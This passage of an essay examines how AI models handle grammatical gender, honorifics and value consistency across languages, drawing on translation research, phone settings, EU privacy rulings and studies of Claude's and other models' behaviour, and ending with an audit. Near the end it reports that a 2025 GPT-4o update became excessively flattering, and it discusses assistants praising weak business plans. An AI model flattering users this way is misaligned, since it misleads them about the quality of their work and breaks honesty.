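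The guide doesn't mention a warmer French option, *Vous avez maintenant accès à…* ("You now have access to…"), which addresses the user without marking gender. The different verb changes the meaning slightly, since people can have access without a subscription. A translator can take ten minutes to find such a phrase for a message that an app will show a million times, but an assistant has to find one for each new sentence, which the models in the mGeNTE test often failed to do. A single masculine adjective describing the user makes an otherwise neutral reply gendered.

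Neutral wording also never gives users a form they would actively like. A woman who would be pleased to read *abonnée* gets the same impersonal notice as everyone else.

### Showing both forms

Google Translate shows a feminine and a masculine translation for some gender-neutral words, phrases and sentences. According to Google's help page, it lists the two alphabetically by label, so "feminine" comes first in English. In Polish the same rule would put *męski* ("masculine") before *żeński* ("feminine"). The feature covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. Users who save one translation have to save both.

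The two versions should differ only in gender, which proved hard to achieve. Google's first system, launched in 2018, produced the masculine and feminine translations separately. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that this system failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible requests, often because the translations also differed in other ways. Its replacement makes one translation, rewrites it in the other gender and checks that nothing else has changed. Google first used it to translate into English from languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. When it offered two versions, that was the correct choice 97% of the time.

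A sentence about two people needs more than two versions. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The secretary was angry with the boss". Each person could be a man or a woman, so there are four Spanish translations. Three people would give eight translations, and *n* people would give 2ⁿ.

To avoid writing them all out, the researchers trained a model to produce one sentence with slots:

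(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*)

The model also links each slot to a person. The first two slots refer to the secretary and have to change together, or the result could be *El secretario estaba enojada*, a male secretary with a feminine "angry". These links would let a user click on "secretary" and change every word that agrees with it.

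In Spanish, 94% of the sentences for which the model offered alternatives needed them, and it found 92% of all the sentences that needed them. Russian was the hardest of the six languages, at 81% and 77%. The model linked at least 91% of slots to the right person in every language. Its slots matched those of human translators much less often (62% in Spanish and 38% in Russian), partly because a correct translation in different words counts as a mismatch. The system offers only masculine and feminine forms.

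Showing both forms suits translation, where users often want one sentence translated and can pick the version they need. It suits conversation less well, because two versions of a 500-word reply are tiresome to read and a voice assistant would have to say both.

### Rewriting for the speaker and the addressee

An assistant's replies often contain both "I" and "you", and the two can differ in gender. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (Alhafni, Obeid and Habash, 2022) gives the example "I am a doctor and you are a nurse", which Google Translate turned into Arabic with a male doctor and a female nurse. Offering only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version would leave out the two versions in which the speaker and listener differ in gender. The paper's online tool therefore has separate gender buttons for the speaker and the listener.

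The table shows the four versions of another sentence, "Really glad to know you, gentlemen" (or "ladies"), from *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022). The Arabic is written in Latin letters.

| Speaker | Addressees | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | *sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sada* |
| Woman | Men | *sa'ida haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sada* |
| Man | Women | *sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikunna ya sayyidat* |
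| Woman | Women | *sa'ida haqqan bi-ma'rifatikunna ya sayyidat* |

The first word, "glad", agrees with the speaker. The ending *-kum* or *-kunna* ("you") and the last word ("gentlemen" or "ladies") agree with the people addressed.

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, describe the system behind the tool. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier labels each word with the person it refers to and its gender. It labels attached pronouns separately, because one Arabic word can refer to two people.
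2. The system replaces only the words that conflict with the requested genders. It first looks for a replacement in its training data, then tries a set of word-formation rules, and finally uses a small neural network that spells out the new word letter by letter.
3. If this gives several possible sentences, a language model picks the most probable one.

The researchers trained and tested the system on film subtitles. It scored 88.42 out of 100 on a measure called M² F₀.₅, which compares the system's changes with those a human made. It combines precision *P*, the share of the system's changes that were right, with recall *R*, the share of the necessary changes that it made:

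F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Here precision (*P*) was 88.86% and recall (*R*) was 86.69%. The formula gives more weight to precision, so a wrong change lowers the score more than a missed one.

On a separate set of sentences, about 7% of the outputs had an error when they were meant for a feminine addressee, compared with 4% for a masculine one. Two thirds of the faulty sentences went wrong in the first step, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of words correctly. Small error rates per word add up over a sentence, and would add up further over a long reply.

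The system can also correct another program's output. Google Translate's Arabic matched human translations best when both people were men and worst when both were women. The gap was 2.63 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap, and fell to 0.48 points after the system rewrote the translations.

A general-purpose language model could do the same job by rewriting whole sentences, but it might also change other things. In the 2022 competition that Alhafni and colleagues organised, none of the five teams beat the existing system. One team used a whole-sentence model that got most of the words right but altered the commas and full stops. It scored 55.45, or 87.04 when the organisers ignored punctuation. Newer models may make fewer unwanted changes.

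### Settings on phones

Someone still has to specify which gender these tools should use. Android 14 and Apple's iOS 17, both from 2023, let apps treat that choice as a setting.

On Android, an app asks the user for a preference and saves it as masculine, feminine or neuter. Its translators supply gendered versions of the messages that need them. If a version is missing, the app shows its default text, which in the French example is the neutral *Abonnement à… activé*. The setting applies to the user, not to other people mentioned in a message.

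An Android app can read the value saved for that app. According to Android Developers' *GrammaticalInflectionManager*, only privileged preinstalled apps with a special permission can read the value for the whole phone. A downloaded assistant would therefore have to ask the user itself. The app's value survives a restart, and the phone backs it up if the user has turned on backups.

Apple offers masculine, feminine and neutral terms of address. Developers can also define other pronouns for a particular language, and Apple's *TermOfAddress* shows how to do this for the English *xey* and *xem*. A set of pronouns is enough for most English sentences, but it doesn't determine how a Spanish adjective should end. Apple's *feminine* defines the feminine term as using feminine pronouns, verb forms and adjective forms for a person. The term describes words, so a user can choose it without stating a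 gender identity.

iPhone users can also add pronouns to their entry in the Contacts app. A notice from Apple that Hi-Network's *Pronoun support comes to iOS 17 Contacts app* quotes promises that only supported Apple apps use these pronouns, and that Apple doesn't share them with other developers. This protects users, but it also means that another company's assistant can't get the information from there.

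Chat assistants seem to have been slower to add such a setting. For Siri in iOS 27, Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists settings for language, voice, response style and personal details such as name and address, but none for grammatical gender. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may differ. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions, such as "use feminine forms for me in Polish", but most people probably discover the need when an assistant gets their gender wrong.

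A dedicated setting should store a separate preference for each language. Someone may want feminine forms in Polish and the *-e* ending in Spanish, and an English speaker may not know what to choose for Hebrew. The setting should also be easy to switch off, because some families share a tablet.

### Telling the model which forms to use

An ordinary app uses a stored preference to choose between sentences that translators have already written. Because an assistant writes new sentences, its software has to pass the preference to the model, usually by adding it to the prompt.

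Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating a person's gender explicitly improves translation in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?* Five open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, translated English sentences into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. In each sentence a pronoun already showed one person's gender, as in "The carpenter built the attendant a desk as a gesture of her love". A Llama model first identified the gender, with 99.34% accuracy. The researchers then gave the gender to the translating model, either as a tag, "carpenter (female)", or as an instruction, "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'".

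The tag raised scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The average gain was less than half a point, on scores between 80 and 86. The improvement was clearer when a Llama model compared the translations in pairs and picked the better one, which was more often the version with gender information. Neither method counts gender errors directly, so the study doesn't show how often the tag changed a word like "carpenter" from masculine to feminine.

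Instructions that gave the wrong gender had a larger effect, lowering the score in all 20 combinations, by 1.3 points on average. The models presumably often followed the instruction even though a pronoun in the sentence contradicted it. An assistant could likewise keep using a stored preference after the user has started writing in another gender. Its instructions should therefore say that the user's latest choice takes priority.

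A prompt may help an assistant more than the small gains suggest. Tran and colleagues told the models something they could have worked out from the sentence, whereas a stored preference adds information that the conversation may not contain.

The instruction should mention word forms ("address the user with feminine forms") and not the person ("the user is a woman"), because a stated gender can change a model's advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether an instruction about word forms avoids this. A rewriter like the Arabic one offers stronger protection. The model could write its reply without seeing the stored preference, so the preference could not affect the advice, and the rewriter could then change the endings to match it. This protection fails if the user's own verbs have revealed their gender to the model. The rewriter would also introduce errors.

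### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the trouble it causes. As a simple rule, the assistant should ask if

*p* × *c* × *n* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *c* is the cost of one wrong form, *n* is the number of sentences it expects to write that mark the user's gender, and *k* is the cost of the question. The rule compares asking with guessing. If neutral wording sounds natural, the assistant needs neither.

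Suppose that 60% of an assistant's Polish users are men, so that a masculine guess has a 40% chance of being wrong. Let one wrong form cost 1, and suppose that a question is as annoying as five wrong forms. The assistant should then ask if 0.4 × 1 × *n* is more than 5, which means from 13 marked sentences upwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the situation:

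- After a user has written *byłam zmęczona* ("I was tired", from a woman), the chance of error may be only 2%. The assistant would need to expect more than 250 marked sentences before a question paid off.
- In a job application in the user's name, a wrong form might cost 20 instead of 1. One marked sentence is then enough, since 0.4 × 20 × 1 = 8.
- If the assistant can store the answer, *n* includes future conversations. At three marked sentences a week, a year's use gives 0.4 × 1 × 156 = 62, far more than the cost of one question.

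*n* depends on the language and the kind of text. Of the competition's 5,000 new Arabic subtitle sentences, all with "I" or "you" in the English version, 38% marked the addressee's gender. At that rate, it would take about 34 sentences of dialogue to reach 13 marked ones. A recipe or a piece of code would contain far fewer marked sentences. The assistant should also leave out of *n* any sentences that come after the user is likely to have revealed or corrected the form anyway.

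The rule is seriously flawed because it averages over people who are affected very differently. The table shows the burden on each person when the assistant expects to write ten marked sentences and uses the masculine unless told otherwise.

| User | Assistant doesn't ask | Assistant asks "masculine or feminine?" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | 5 |
| Woman | 10 | 5 |
| Non-binary person whom neither form fits | 10 | 15 |

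For 600 men and 400 women, the total burden is 4,000 if the assistant doesn't ask and 5,000 if it does, so under the rule it shouldn't ask. But women bear the entire 4,000, and each of them would be better off if the assistant asked. The smaller a group is, the less the rule protects it. If only one user in ten were a woman, the assistant could write 49 marked sentences without reaching the threshold for asking, and every woman would read 49 wrong forms.

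The last row shows that a question with two answers can make things worse for a non-binary person, who has to deal with the question and still gets a form that doesn't fit. Adding a "neither, where possible" option helps, although the assistant can't always avoid both forms in Polish or Hebrew.

A developer could instead limit the number of wrong forms that any one user is likely to get. The developer could also put a short note under the first reply about where to change the form of address. Men who are happy with the masculine could ignore the note, so it would bother them much less than a question would. However, some women would overlook it.

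### How to ask, and what to do after a mistake

The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported that DeepL, a German translation company, had launched Clarify, which asks users about ambiguous parts of their text, including gender. It works between English and German. In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, the team says it worried about overwhelming people with unnecessary questions. Clarify groups its questions so that users don't have to keep specifying whether the same lawyer is a man or a woman. Early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, but the finished product takes about two.

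Translators expect to check details, but someone talking to an assistant may just want an answer. The assistant should normally answer first, in neutral wording if it can, and ask afterwards. This matters most when the user is in a hurry or in distress. A person describing chest pain should not have to choose a verb ending before getting help. But the user may send a draft immediately, so if a letter needs a gendered "I" and nothing shows the writer's gender, the assistant should ask before writing it, or at least point out the words to check.

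An assistant that asks should ask which word forms to use. In Polish, it can write *Której formy mam używać: zrobiłeś czy zrobiłaś?* ("Which form should I use?", followed by the masculine and feminine of "you did"). The question itself marks nobody's gender, and the examples make the reason for asking clear. "Are you a man or a woman?" requests more information than the assistant needs to choose a form. The user should also be able to say "neither" or ignore the question.

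If the user ignores the question, the assistant should use neutral wording as far as possible. It should not ask again in that conversation, because repeating the question would make an optional answer compulsory.

Some users will correct the assistant without being asked. A woman might write *zrobiłam, nie zrobiłem* ("I did", in the feminine, not the masculine). The assistant should then apologise briefly, switch forms and correct any draft she might still use. A long apology would make her spend more time on the mistake. The assistant also has to keep using the new form, even though its earlier masculine verbs are still in the conversation. The software could help by adding the correction to the model's instructions.

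A correction doesn't always describe the user. "Make it feminine" may refer to a friend who is sending the letter. The assistant should apply the correction to that letter and check before saving it as the user's own preference.

### Privacy under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A form of address stored in a user's account fits that definition. So does a gender that software has inferred and linked to the account, even if the guess is wrong. Gender is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which includes health and sexual orientation, but the ordinary rules still apply, including data minimisation, which limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose.

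The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to forms of address in January 2025. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers buying tickets online to choose *Monsieur* or *Madame*, and the association Mousse complained. As the court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) explains, the court found that a company doesn't need a customer's title to carry out a transport contract. SNCF could instead address its customers with "generic, inclusive expressions", which the court considered workable and less intrusive.

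The court did not ban collecting titles outright. A company may process data for a legitimate interest if it tells customers what that interest is, collects only what is strictly necessary and doesn't override their rights, particularly where there is a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, then decided the case in July 2025. Its *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory* accepts that many customers expect a title but says an optional field achieves the same result.

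An assistant has a better reason than a railway to store a form of address. SNCF can write to its customers in French without using a title, but an assistant that chats with someone in Polish for months will find it hard to avoid gendered verbs. This makes an optional setting easier to justify, but not a compulsory one, because the assistant can still reply to someone who leaves it blank. Neither ruling was about AI, and a court might treat a chat service differently.

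Saving an inferred gender is harder to justify than saving a preference the user chose. If a user writes *byłam* (Polish for "I was", in the feminine form), an assistant can use feminine forms in its reply without adding "female" to a profile. The conversation log already contains the verb, but a separate label is easier to search and to use for advertising, and the user may not know that it exists.

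To get the grammar right, a developer could store just "Polish: feminine forms", with no field for sex or gender identity. This entry would still be personal data, and people could draw conclusions from it, but it would record only what the user asked for. The app could keep it on the user's device and send it only with conversations in Polish. When the user changes the setting, the software should overwrite the old value instead of keeping a history, because a record of a switch from masculine to feminine forms could reveal that someone is transgender.

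## What it takes to hold the same values in every language

An assistant might follow a different rule in each language, using a stored preference in Polish, neutral wording in French and the ordinary polite pronoun in Bangla. A developer who wants it to have the same values everywhere has to decide whether to standardize the wording rule, the way the assistant treats people, or its readiness to follow local custom.

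### One reply in three languages

Suppose a user suspects that a new medicine is causing headaches, and the assistant replies in English, "You are right. Ask your doctor before you change the dose." The reply doesn't show the user's gender or rank, or the doctor's gender. The table shows how the reply could change in other languages under each idea of consistency.

| | German | Hebrew | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
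| Same wording rule: mark nothing about people that the English leaves out | *Stimmt. Vor einer Änderung der Dosis ärztlichen Rat einholen.* | *Nakhon. Kedai lekabel ye'utz refu'i lifnei shinui ha-minun.* | *Kothata thik. Matra bodlanor age daktarer poramorsho neoa bhalo.* |
| Same treatment: address every adult personally, correctly and with equal respect | *Sie haben recht*, then "get medical advice", which avoids the doctor's gender | *At tzodeket* to a woman and *ata tzodek* to a man, once the assistant knows which | *Apni thik bolechhen* to every adult |
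| Local custom: write what most native speakers would | *Sie haben recht*, then often *Ihren Arzt*, a male doctor | *Ata tzodek*, the masculine, to anyone whose gender is unknown | *Apni* to an older person, often *tumi* to a student |

The sentences in the top row all mean roughly "That's right. Before changing the dose, it is best to get medical advice." They are grammatical, but none of them addresses the reader, and the German one sounds like a package leaflet. The assistant would speak directly to English speakers but impersonally to Hebrew speakers. To treat both equally well, it needs gendered Hebrew forms, which the wording rule forbids. Following custom also conflicts with equal treatment, because a Hebrew-speaking woman may be addressed with a masculine verb, and a student in Dhaka may be addressed with a less respectful pronoun than an older neighbour would be.

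A wording rule is the easiest to check, since an auditor can search for gendered endings without judging anyone's intentions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that clear rules in general are transparent and predictable but often fail to anticipate situations. For example, a ban on gendered forms that causes no difficulty in English would rule out the word "you" in Hebrew. A rule to be "as formal as the English" would give no guidance in Bangla, since English "you" doesn't distinguish *apni* from *tumi*.

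Equal treatment is closer to what users care about than consistent rules across languages. A woman in Tel Aviv has little reason to mind whether the assistant follows the same rule in Hebrew and Polish, but she may well mind if it addresses men correctly and her incorrectly. However, people disagree about what equal respect requires. Using *apni*, the polite Bengali "you", for every adult treats them equally in one sense, but an older man may expect the assistant to show him more respect than it shows his grandson.

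The argument for following custom is that words are polite only by convention. Someone who refuses on principle to choose between *apni* and *tumi* isn't being neutral and may seem cold. Following custom also keeps a foreign company from reforming other people's languages. But speakers of a language may disagree about a custom, as German speakers do about the gender star, and some customs are unequal, such as saying *tui* to subordinates. An assistant that writes to millions of people may also strengthen a custom by following it.

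It seems reasonable not to weigh these three aims equally, but to choose forms by custom within the limits of equal treatment, and to use wording rules only within a single language. The German assistant would then say *Sie* and avoid giving the doctor a gender, and the Bangla one would say *apni*. The Hebrew one would start with impersonal wording and switch to the user's own forms once it knew them. The advice itself should be the same under any of the three aims.

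### How Claude's values differ between languages

Languages differ in more than forms of address. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses a sample of 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

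A Claude model labelled each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. The team had condensed this list by hand from 3,307 values found in earlier work. They then looked for values that often occurred together. Replies labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so warmth and rigour became the two ends of one axis. The table shows the four axes and the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way.

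| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Going along with what the user wants: Arabic | Guarding against risk and harm: English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and positive framing: Hindi and Arabic | Accuracy and correction: English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in detail: English | Doing only what the user asked: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Admitting errors and uncertainty: Dutch | Giving a polished, confident answer: Indonesian |

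English and Arabic fell on opposite sides of all four axes. Languages differed most on warmth or rigour and on candour or execution.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. This figure measures how well four numbers summarise 339 labels, not how much of the variation is due to language. Because the other 85% lies outside the axes, Claude could have the same four averages in two languages and still behave differently.

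Average differences can also be hard to see in a single conversation. Opus 4.7 scored an average of 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 scored an average of 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

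The team controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed in each conversation. The differences therefore aren't simply due to Hindi speakers asking about different things. But Claude also identified the topics and the users' values, so its misreadings could affect both the results and the controls.

Using Claude as the labeller is a particular problem for languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark politeness. Anthropic describes Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic as including polite language, humour and affirming people's ideas. A labeller might mistake a required *aap*, the respectful Hindi "you", for a sign of warmth. This could explain only part of the result, since grammar doesn't require humour or praise. Researchers could test this by changing *aap* to *tum* in a sample of Hindi replies, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the labels change.

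Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how much variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training may work less well in languages with less text to learn from. The kind of text could also matter, for example if professional writing is overrepresented in some languages.

In the team's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Custom can justify gentler phrasing in Hindi, but not leaving the Hindi speaker with a higher opinion of the plan, because an investor will judge it the same way whatever language the feedback was in.

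### Personas and politeness

Users of different languages rarely bring exactly the same problem, so researchers also test models with matched questions. For *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, two MIT researchers took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested each of 12 languages in two ways. In the first, the model received a question machine-translated into that language and answered in the same language, and the researchers had the answer translated back into English. In the second, the model received the English question and answered in English "as a native speaker" of, say, Korean.

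The models gave different advice under the two methods. With a persona, they used more friendly and positive words, but their answers were less concrete, less attentive to people's feelings and less helpful for planning what to do. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. With a persona, they favoured confrontation more and the less direct approach less.

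One question was about a boyfriend who answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him the criticism was meant to improve the relationship. The English answer from a "native Korean speaker" suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

A developer therefore cannot find out how an assistant treats Korean users by asking it in English to pretend to be Korean. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to what Korean speakers would say. To find out, the researchers would need answers from Korean speakers, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about real communities.

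Translation also limits what the comparison can show. Only the native-language method used translated questions, and these were less faithful in some languages than others. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, questions translated into Japanese and back scored 0.876 on average, compared with 0.976 for Spanish. The researchers also did all their analysis of the answers in English, which removes Korean speech levels and most Spanish gender endings. The results therefore cover the content and tone of advice, but provide little evidence of whether an answer addressed its reader correctly.

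The user's own politeness can also affect an answer. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested this with PLUM, a collection of 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five styles: two kinds of politeness, two kinds of rudeness, and plain directness. They put each prompt to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, then scored the 22,500 answers on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and readability.

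Polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, but not in every model or language. English prompts worked best when courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when deferential and indirect, and Spanish prompts when assertive. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, so newer models may respond differently.

If the Hindi result holds, people who write blunt Hindi, perhaps because they learned the language late, may get worse answers. They also have fewer ways than English speakers to avoid choosing a level of respect. The English "tell me" doesn't mark one, but in Hindi it is *batao* to an equal and *bataiye* to someone the speaker treats with respect. However, Mehta and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, not whether the answers recommended the same thing. Two answers can be equally clear and detailed even if one recommends seeing a doctor and the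 other recommends waiting.

### What developers have written down

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues hope that Claude's core identity stays the same across conversations while its tone and style adapt. They don't give a rule for grammatical gender or honorifics, and Anthropic's values study notes that the constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary across languages.

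The passages about language are brief. By default, Claude should answer in the user's language. In one worked example, a company has told Claude to respond "only in formal English" and a user writes in French. If the company's intention is unclear, Claude might reply formally in both languages. Formal French normally uses *vous*, so the example also happens to settle the pronoun. Without such an instruction, Claude has to choose the pronoun itself.

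Under the constitution, Claude should not make "unfounded assumptions" about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same reasoning could apply to gender, but grammar makes it harder to follow. An assistant can leave its guess about a user's age out of an English reply, but a Polish reply that uses a masculine verb form for the user reveals an assumption about gender, or at least looks like one.

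In another passage, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best reply for all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". They use this exercise mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but it also suits grammatical defaults. If half of 1,000 Polish users asking for a recipe are women, a policy of replying with a masculine verb misaddresses 500 people, even though the mistake would seem trivial in any one conversation.

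Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political topics and prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". This is harder to apply to grammar. In German, for example, some people object even to *Studierende*, the most neutral word for students.

OpenAI distinguishes more explicitly between style and substance. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for how its models should behave, lets adaptations for a country change only low-priority defaults called guidelines, unless the law requires more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, which a model may adjust to fit the context without an instruction. Truthfulness and objectivity rank higher, and only an explicit instruction can change them.

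Forms of address fit well into the distinction between style and values. A model could move from *Sie* to *du* because a German user writes casually, but it shouldn't become less truthful for that reason. Gender-fair wording is harder to classify, since users who like the gender star may see it as a matter of style, while users who dislike it may see it as a political position. A model could pick it up from context if it counts as style, but should wait for an instruction if it affects objectivity.

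The rule also limits how far local adaptation can go. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values" as well as local languages and laws. A custom of softening criticism could change the tone of feedback on a business plan, but the feedback would still have to be accurate. The constitution similarly tells Claude not to create false impressions, even through "selective emphasis", which would rule out praising a weak plan so warmly that its owner misses the criticism.

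Published rules don't guarantee that a model follows them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery. Flattery in Hindi or Arabic could be harder to notice if the people checking the model mostly read English.

### Whose values a constitution contains

Even a model that followed its constitution perfectly might not be culturally neutral. Pourdavood (2026) argues in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups write constitutions, so models trained on them may reflect those groups' perspectives. Askell and colleagues accept part of this, saying that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and that they aim for judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

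Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and compared Claude's answers with data from 90 countries. Countries differ widely on these questions, and Claude received them both as direct survey questions and as requests for advice. The requests for advice matter because a model may describe its values in one way and give advice that reflects others.

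Comparing a model's answers with those of people in different countries can show which countries' answers the model's resemble, but it can't by itself show that the constitution is the reason. The resemblance could also come from the model's training text or the people who rated its replies. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the constitution, or with constitutions written by different groups.

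Language is a smaller but clearer example of how authors' backgrounds can matter. Askell and colleagues call Claude "it" and explain that they don't mean to imply that Claude is a mere object. That is enough for English, but in Polish Claude also has to choose between the masculine *sprawdziłem* and the feminine *sprawdziłam* for "I checked", which the explanation doesn't cover. Somebody drafting in Polish would probably have run into that question early on.

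The usual reply is that every training method reflects a culture, and a constitution at least puts it in writing. If a developer relied only on human ratings, the raters' preferences would shape the model, but no one could read them. People from other traditions can criticise a published document, as Navon (2026) did in *Claude's Constitution* from the standpoint of Jewish ethics, after Anthropic asked for feedback.

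OpenAI takes some outside input on its Model Spec, but its employees write and approve it. The company consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies for the February 2025 version, and acknowledges in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A developer could share more of the decisions by keeping one set of principles and asking native speakers to write a supplement for each language, covering pronouns, default forms and the assistant's own "I". The supplements would differ, but readers could check each one against the shared principles.

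### A worked audit

An auditor could test whether an assistant meets such principles by comparing its replies to matched prompts in English, German, Polish, Hebrew and Bangla. The prompts might cover 200 situations, such as a headache after a new medicine, feedback on a business plan or a dispute with a landlord. Native speakers would write each prompt from a shared list of facts, because a literal translation might sound odd or change the level of politeness. Every version would name the same country, so that a question about rent involves the same law in every language.

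The main set of prompts contains no clue to the user's gender or rank. The Polish prompts therefore avoid first-person statements in the past tense, and the Hebrew prompts avoid them in the present tense. The Bangla prompts ask *ki kora uchit?* ("what should one do?"), which doesn't address the assistant as *apni* or *tumi*. A second set with masculine and feminine forms could test whether the user's implied gender changes the advice.

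The auditor scores three things separately:

- **Unsupported assumptions.** A reply fails if it gives the user or anyone else a gender that the prompt doesn't support, or uses a form of address other than the usual one between adult strangers. Without that exception, every Bangla reply containing "you" would fail. German nouns such as *Ihr Arzt* ("your doctor", masculine) are disputed, so the auditor should report the German result with and without them.
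- **Respect.** Native speakers of different ages and genders read the original reply and say whether they would be happy to be addressed that way. Language models would be cheaper judges, but they were unreliable on Korean speech levels.
- **Sameness of advice.** Bilingual readers write down each reply's main recommendation and how urgent it is. A reply passes if these match the most common answer across the five languages. Using the English reply as the standard would assume that English is right.

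The table shows invented results for an imaginary model, judged against invented thresholds. To pass, the model must keep unsupported assumptions to at most 10% of replies, get approval from at least 80% of native speakers and give matching advice in at least 90% of replies.

| Language | Replies with an unsupported assumption | Native speakers happy with the form | Replies with matching advice |
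|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 93% | 95% |
| German | 6% | 88% | 94% |
| Polish | 4% | **61%** | 94% |
| Hebrew | **71%** | 82% | 93% |
| Bangla | 3% | 90% | **70%** |

The figures in bold mark failures. In Polish, the model avoids gender so thoroughly that it sounds like a form letter. In Hebrew, it uses the masculine for nearly everyone, which most readers accept as normal. In Bangla, it always says *apni* and sounds polite, but it recommends something different in three cases out of ten. For example, it encourages the owner of a weak business plan to go ahead.

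Averaging the three measures would hide these failures. If the auditor first converted the first column to the share of replies without an unsupported assumption, Bangla would average 86% and Polish 84%, so both would pass if the pass mark were 80%.

Averages within a measure can also mislead. If equal numbers of men and women took part, the Hebrew approval rate of 82% could come from 96% approval among men and 68% among women. The custom would then look acceptable mainly because approval from the people it suits raised the average.

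With only 200 replies per language in this audit, chance could easily explain the one-point gap in advice between English and German, but it could not plausibly explain the 25-point gap between English and Bangla.

The auditor should still ask each Bangla question twice. If the model chose randomly between two recommendations, giving the more common one 70% of the time, its two answers would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and its advice in Bangla would be unstable. If the answers agreed 95% of the time, the model would be consistently giving Bangla speakers different advice in some situations.

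The Bangla failure is the most urgent because it affects what people do and they are unlikely to notice it. A Polish user can see that a reply is stiff, and a Hebrew-speaking woman can see that a verb is masculine, but a Bangla speaker doesn't see the advice the model gives in German. The developer should repeat all three measurements after each repair. For example, rewriting the Hebrew replies in neutral wording might cut unsupported assumptions from 71% to 8%, but it could lower approval from 82% to 63%, which would leave Hebrew with the same problem as Polish.
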